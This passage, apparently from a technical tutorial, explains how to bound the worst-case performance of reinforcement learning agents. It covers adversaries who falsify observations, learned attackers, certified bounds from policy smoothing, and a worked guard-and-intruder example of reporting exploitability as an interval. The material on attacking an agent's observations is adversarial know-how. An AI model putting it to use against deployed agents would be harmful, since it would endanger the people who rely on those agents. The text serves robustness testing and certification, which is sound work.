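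If the probabilities of chance events are unknown, testers can estimate them by sampling, but the result holds only with high probability. Suppose the explored part of the game has 10,000 nodes and at most ten endings are possible once both players have fixed all their moves. By Zhang and Sandholm's formula, testers need about 290,000 samples of a chance event that happens in every game to estimate every average payoff to within 0.05 with 99% confidence.

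### Adversaries who change what the agent sees

An adversary may also tamper with the agent's observations, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) describes this as a state-adversarial MDP. When the true state is $s$, the adversary shows the agent a false state $\hat s$ from an allowed set $B(s)$. The agent acts on $\hat s$, but the environment continues from $s$. Without the restriction to $B(s)$, the adversary could hide all information about the true state.

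If the agent is fixed, the adversary again faces an ordinary MDP, in which her actions are the false observations:

$$P_\pi(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,P(s'\mid s,a),\qquad \hat s\in B(s).$$

The 2020 paper proves that some optimal adversary is deterministic and that a Bellman equation gives its value. If there are finitely many states and finitely many false observations, all the exact methods from earlier sections apply.

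Suppose the guard reads the alert level from a display and the intruder can change what it shows. In state H, she can make the guard believe the alert is low, so that it watches door 2 with probability only 0.3. In L, she can make it believe the alert is high. The certificate had $U(L)=0.93$ and $U(H)=0.75$, and these new options add four inequalities:

| True state and action | Display shows | Right-hand side | Bound |
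|---|---|---|---|
| L, door 1 | High | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 | 0.93 |
| L, door 2 | High | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 | 0.93 |
| H, door 1 | Low | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| H, door 2 | Low | 0.7 | 0.75 |

All four hold, so 0.93 is still a valid upper bound. Waiting needs no new inequality because its result doesn't depend on the guard. The false display raises the success rate of an intruder who never waits from 0.85 to 0.91, but it doesn't help the best intruder, who still gets in with probability 0.921. A tester who repeated the attack with only the weaker intruder might wrongly conclude that the display had made the guard more vulnerable in the worst case.

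A camera image can be altered in too many ways to list. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) therefore uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses false observations, then trains the agent and the adversary alternately. This adversary gives a lower bound on the damage and has the same weaknesses as any other learned adversary.

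For an upper bound, *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds random noise to everything the agent observes. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The adversary has a budget $B$ for the whole game, which limits the square root of the sum of all her squared changes. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ when nobody attacks it, its success rate under attack is at least

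$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The proof relies on the fact that noise hides small changes. If the changes are small compared with $\sigma$, the noisy observations in an attacked game look much like those in a normal one. The agent can't react very differently to observations that are hard to tell apart, whatever network it uses. The formula gives these guaranteed success rates:

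| Success rate without an attack | $B/\sigma=0.5$ | $B/\sigma=1$ | $B/\sigma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 61% | 24% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% |

The bound uses only the agent's success rate, so it may be much too pessimistic for a particular agent. A tester can also bound the average total reward by applying the formula to the probability that the total reward falls below each possible threshold and combining the results.

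Here, playing more games without an attack does improve the guarantee, because the theorem already bounds the adversary's effect and we only have to measure $p$. An agent that wins 1,000 such games in a row has a true win rate of at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, which guarantees a win rate of about 96% under attack when $B/\sigma=1$. After 10,000 straight wins, the guarantee rises to about 99.2%.

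Long games are harder to certify. Changing each of 100 observations by 0.1 uses a budget of 1, but changing each of 10,000 observations by the same amount uses a budget of 10. At $\sigma=1$, the bound is then practically zero even for an agent that almost always wins. More noise would help, but it also makes the agent play worse. The guarantee covers only the agent with the noise, so developers have to keep adding noise after deployment.

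*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses smoothing to certify individual actions as well as total reward. If the allowed changes provably can't alter any of the agent's actions during a game, the attacked game proceeds just like a normal one. The paper also uses a search to tighten the bound on total reward, and applies its methods to existing agents in two Atari games, a driving simulation and a pole-balancing task.

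*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends reward bounds to adversaries who alter the agent's actions instead of its observations. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents so that the guarantee holds under larger changes. Its lower bound on the average return is also statistical, since it comes from a finite number of noisy games.

None of these bounds would guarantee a Go program's performance against a strange but legal sequence of moves. Such moves change the actual board, and the program receives the correct position as input, so a bound on sensor attacks can't replace a bound on opponents.

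### Reporting both bounds

The best-response value lies somewhere between the gain of the strongest known adversary and the best proven upper bound, so a test report can give both as an interval. For the guard, the intruder who never waits gives 0.85 and the certificate gives 0.93. A reader who doesn't know the true value of 0.921 can still compare the interval with a requirement:

| Highest acceptable success rate | Verdict on the guard |
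|---|---|
| 0.95 | Passes, because no intruder exceeds 0.93 |
| 0.90 | Undecided |
| 0.80 | Fails, because an actual intruder reaches 0.85 |

We can't tell from the interval whether the adversary is weak or the proof is loose. Here most of the gap comes from the adversary, whose result is 0.071 below the true value, while the certificate is only 0.009 above it. At a limit of 0.90, a tighter proof could not have settled the question, because every valid upper bound is at least 0.921, but an intruder who waits in H would have settled it by exceeding the limit. At a limit of 0.925, settling it would have required a tighter proof.

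To turn this into an interval for exploitability, one subtracts the game value. If the game value is itself known only to lie between $\underline v$ and $\overline v$, and the best-response value between $\underline B$ and $\overline B$, then

$$\underline B-\overline v\;\le\;\text{exploitability}\;\le\;\overline B-\underline v.$$

For the guard, this gives an interval from 0.017 to 0.097 around the true exploitability of 0.088.

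Measured bounds need a margin for sampling error. If the 0.85 came from 1,000 games instead of a calculation, the lower bound should be about 0.83 for 95% confidence. If the upper bound is also statistical, as it is with smoothing, the chances of error add up, so two bounds that each fail at most 2.5% of the time give an interval that is right at least 95% of the time.

The upper and lower bounds must refer to the same agent, the same rules and the same class of adversaries. For Full Cards, the four-action model would give an upper bound of 90 mBB/h and the real game a lower bound of 2,403, but a lower bound can't exceed an upper bound on the same quantity. It is therefore worth attacking an agent that already has a certificate, because an adversary that clearly beats the upper bound reveals an error in the proof or its assumptions.

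For many agents, the only proven upper bound on exploitability is the maximum the rules allow. With that bound, the better of the two estimates for Timbers and colleagues' Go agents would become an interval from about 90% to 100%. The interval for their later chess agent, which the adversary never beat, would be 0% to 100%.
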